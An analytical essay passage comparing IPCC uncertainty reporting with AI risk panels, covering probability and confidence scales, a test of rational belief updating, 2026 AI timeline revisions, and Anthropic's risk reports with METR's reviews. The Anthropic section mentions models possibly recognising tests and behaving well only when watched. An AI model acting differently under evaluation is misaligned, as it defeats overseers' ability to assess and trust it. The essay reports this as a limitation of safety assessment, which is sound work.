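Oppenheimer and his colleagues were right about how people read, but without a usable model, any upper limit the IPCC published would have been a guess. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) traced the missing projection for West Antarctica partly to new research and partly to the way the IPCC chose its authors and organised them into writing groups. James Hansen (2007) blamed caution among scientists in general, and warned that they might regret their "reticence" if it helped to lock in a disaster.

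In an interview with Peck (2007), Oppenheimer suggested expert elicitation as one remedy, and Bamber and colleagues later used it to estimate how much the ice sheets could add to sea level. The IPCC used another remedy in 2021, when it published a likely range for sea level and also stated that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. It gave that figure low confidence.

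An AI panel could easily repeat the mistake of 2007. Its members might agree on numbers for cybercrime and fraud, fail to agree on loss of control, and publish a table that covers only the first two. Readers would then take the total as the risk from AI. A row for loss of control that gave the members' lowest and highest estimates, or just "not estimated", would be much harder to overlook than a warning in the text.

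### Probability and confidence

The IPCC's statement about 2 metres of sea-level rise combines two kinds of judgment that the panel keeps on separate scales. The likelihood scale describes how probable an outcome is, with labels such as "likely", "very likely" and, at the bottom, "exceptionally unlikely", which means at most 1%. The confidence scale describes how much the panel trusts a finding, in five levels from very low to very high. The panel assigns a higher level when the evidence is stronger and experts agree more about it.

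If one AI panel put the chance of catastrophe at 5% after years of consistent experiments and another did so after an afternoon of discussion, they would report the same likelihood on these scales but different levels of confidence. The scales are cruder than Lohn's belief and plausibility, but they need no formula and experts can learn them in minutes.

Readers often misunderstand the IPCC's terms for uncertainty, and studies cited in Pearce and Mahony's *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* show that people outside science have particular trouble with them. Printing the number beside each term would help. Explaining why confidence is low would also help, because conflicting studies call for a different response than a lack of studies.

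Existing AI panels have avoided putting probabilities on catastrophe. More than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the International AI Safety Report in February 2026. It uses words rather than probabilities to describe a wide range of expert opinion on loss of control. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's mandate is to summarise existing research once a year without prescribing policy, and it does not include a request for probabilities.

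This restraint is sensible given how little the experts agree, and it avoids creating an official number for later surveys to copy. But it leaves journalists to quote the personal estimates of famous researchers instead, and it makes changes in expert opinion hard to follow. If a panel writes "experts disagree" two years running, a reader cannot tell whether typical estimates have stayed at 2% or risen to 20%. Either panel could publish its members' anonymous answers in an appendix and still decline to endorse a single figure.

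### When an estimate should move

Once a panel publishes numbers, readers can ask whether it revises them sensibly. An expert who says 20% today but expects to say 30% next year already has reason to give more than 20%. A consistent forecaster's possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the present one. A rise and a fall need not be equally likely. Suppose an expert who says 20% is waiting for a safety test. There is a 25% chance of an alarming result, which would raise the estimate to 50%, and a 75% chance of a reassuring one, which would lower it to 10%. A fall is three times as likely as a rise, but the average is still 20%.

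In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin built a test on this principle. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability p and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0 or 100%. If a forecaster is consistent, then on average

total movement = uncertainty at the start − uncertainty at the end

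The right-hand side is the uncertainty that the forecaster has resolved. The safety test shows how this works:

| Result | Chance | New estimate | Movement | Uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 25% | 50% | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Reassuring | 75% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Weighted average | | 20% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The alarming result leaves the expert less certain than before, so the two sides differ for each individual result and match only on average.

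Now take an expert whose answers in five surveys are 5%, 20%, 5%, 20% and 5%. The movement is 4 × 0.15², or 0.09, yet the expert is as uncertain at the end as at the start. A consistent estimate that starts at 5% cannot, on average, have a total movement of more than 0.0475, however often it is revised. One expert might exceed that by chance, but if most of a panel did, its members would be overreacting to the news.

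An estimate that stays at 5% has no movement and resolves no uncertainty, so it passes the test whether or not the expert has followed the evidence. Many flat estimates together are more informative. If the members of a panel claim to have learned a great deal about many different AI risks, many of their estimates should have moved, some up and some down. If hardly any did, the members either learned little that bears on those risks or failed to use what they learned. Nobody can run this check on AI Impacts' repeated medians of 5%, because each survey reached a different set of people.

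The same arithmetic works for a temperature, with variance (the square of the standard deviation) as the measure of uncertainty. If we treat the IPCC's likely ranges for ECS as the middle 66% of a bell curve, the 2001 range has a variance of about 2.5 and the 2021 range about 0.6. Learning enough to reduce the variance that much should typically have moved the centre of the range by about 1.4°C, but it moved by only 0.25°C, from 3 to 3.25°C. A change that small would happen about one time in seven, so this is weak evidence that the 2001 range was wider than it needed to be. The IPCC may also have been surer than the label "likely" suggested.

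### Three sets of AI forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes regular updates to its forecasts. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become only slightly shorter and that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident.

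Three months later, the forecasters revised their estimates sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In August he had given a 50% chance that AI would outperform a company's best human researchers before 2029. In November all the forecasters expected this to happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

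A jump like this does not show that the forecasters were inconsistent. A single revision that starts from 50% cannot fail Augenblick and Rabin's test, because its movement always equals the reduction in uncertainty. Moving from 50% to 80%, for example, produces a movement of 0.09 and cuts uncertainty by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.16. All three updates in 2026 pointed toward earlier dates, but if earlier and later were equally likely each time, all three would point in the same direction about a quarter of the time. The rule about averages applies to probabilities, not to median dates, which can drift predictably.

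The 4% is more informative because it bears on whether to keep trusting the model. If a rival model had given the same speed-up a 40% chance, someone who had trusted the first model nine times as much as the rival would now trust the two about equally. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model but could not reach strong conclusions about what had gone wrong.

Their new forecast also relies heavily on one source. They checked it with several simple extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. That agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because several of the methods start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's own reports of how much AI helps its staff. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, much of the reason for the revision disappears.

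Larger panels have changed their estimates more slowly. In April and May 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first wave in mid-2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

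Individual changes were bigger than those averages suggest. 15% of the participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one, so the average squared change was above 0.26. If the participants were consistent, the variance of their individual forecasts should have fallen by at least that much. The institute could check this, because it asks for a probability for each level.

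The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that beats most professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If they do agree by then, the median expert saw a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039, which implies an overall chance of about 20% by that year. In November, the AI Futures forecasters put the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Most of the gap between the two forecasts probably comes from the choice of forecasters rather than the six months of news between them.

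People who expected faster AI progress have recently been more accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to first solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. OpenAI's AI agents solved one, and the company published the computer-checked solution in September 2026.

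If forecasters keep missing in the same direction, readers can predict their next revision, which should not be possible. Todd traces many of his own early misses to his decision to set forecasts about halfway between the old trend in AI progress and the faster one that began in 2024. He corrected this by the end of 2025 and did better afterwards. Because so many of the misses share this cause, they amount to far fewer separate tests than there were misses. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on total employment and economic output by now.

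In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

These forecasts cover how fast AI will advance and how much it will matter, not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. A panel should publish such forecasts separately from its estimate of that risk.

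### Who checks the estimate?

AI companies have started to publish their own risk assessments. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) grades its claims in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models, meaning models with harmful aims of their own, from "very low" to "low".

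One of Anthropic's main claims is that severe hidden misalignment, present across most of a model's behaviour, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four arguments, based on earlier models, on deliberately bad training, on how it trained the current models and on tests of those models. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. Suppose someone starts at even odds and each argument alone would lower the probability to 25%. Four independent arguments would lower it to about 1.2%, but if all four shared a flaw it might still be 25%. One possible flaw, which Anthropic lists as a limitation, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well only when it notices a test, that could undermine several of the arguments at once.

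Outside reviewers can look for such flaws. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report and found that it did not adequately support a rating of "very low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covered the August report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

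A reader who saw only the word "low" from both sides would miss this disagreement, which affects how the risk will change as the models improve. The risk will rise if they are safe because they are weak, but it might not if they are safe because of good training.

METR acknowledges limits to its October review. It worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's review.

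METR had much more access for its November work on how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. This time Anthropic did use its right to redact. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR also had considerable uncertainty about how to interpret that evidence. The AI Futures Project based its sharp revision on this assessment, so outsiders cannot fully check one of the year's most important forecasts.

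Climate scientists can check one another's work far more easily than AI risk researchers can. Nic Lewis was able to repeat the 2020 review of climate sensitivity with his own assumptions because the data and method were public. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are talking about auditing AI companies before the science is ready, since there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control. Auditors need an agreed standard, and researchers can develop one only if they can see and criticise the evidence. An AI panel should therefore publish what reviewers were allowed to see along with their verdict.

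### Acting before the range narrows

Governments acted on climate change without waiting for a narrower range. They agreed on the UN convention in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, when the likely range was still at least 2.5°C wide. Global emissions have kept rising despite these measures, but better knowledge of ECS would probably not have settled the disputes over who should pay.

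The economist Martin Weitzman argued that an unresolved range can be a reason to do more. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he used the studies available in 2007 to suggest a 5% chance that climate sensitivity is above 7°C and a 1% chance that it is above 10°C. If damage at those temperatures is severe enough, these small probabilities can account for most of the expected loss. He also proved that the expected loss has no upper limit under certain assumptions, including that probabilities fall only slowly as outcomes become more extreme and that people would pay almost anything to avoid total ruin. Critics such as William Nordhaus replied that these conditions are quite special. The proof is also a poor guide to priorities, because any disaster that meets its conditions would justify unlimited spending. Even without the proof, a policy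 based only on the middle of a range can miss most of the danger.

Mark Freeman, Gernot Wagner and Richard Zeckhauser applied similar reasoning to the IPCC's 2013 decision to lower the bottom of its range and drop its best estimate. In *Climate Sensitivity Uncertainty: When Is Good News Bad?* (2015), they showed that this apparently good news could leave people worse off, because it also meant more uncertainty. Suppose, for example, that damage grows with the cube of the warming.

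| Beliefs about ECS | Average ECS | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Before: 20% on 2°C, 60% on 3°C, 20% on 4.5°C | 3.1°C | 100 |
| Lower bottom only: 20% on 1.5°C, 60% on 3°C, 20% on 4.5°C | 3.0°C | 97 |
| Lower bottom and a less certain middle: 30% on 1.5°C, 40% on 3°C, 30% on 4.5°C | 3.0°C | 109 |

If only the bottom of the range falls, expected damage falls. But if scientists also become less sure of the middle, some probability moves to the top, where the damage is greatest, and expected damage rises by 9% even though average sensitivity falls. An AI panel whose median falls from 5% to 4% might likewise have grown more worried about the worst outcomes, which is another reason to publish more than a median.

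Waiting can still make sense if better evidence will come soon. Suppose a government sees a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe, spread evenly over the next 25 years. It thinks the true figure is either zero or 10%, with even odds, and that five years of research would show which. A safeguard would eliminate the risk. Waiting for the research carries a 1% chance of catastrophe in the meantime, but also a 50% chance of learning that the safeguard is unnecessary. The government should therefore buy the safeguard now if it costs less than 2% of the loss from a catastrophe, wait if it costs between 2% and 8%, and do without it if it costs more.

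If the research took 20 years instead of five, waiting would never be the best choice, because by then most of the danger would have passed or the catastrophe would have happened. The likely range for climate sensitivity took more than 40 years to narrow, so a government that plans to wait for agreement on AI risk needs a specific reason to expect agreement sooner.
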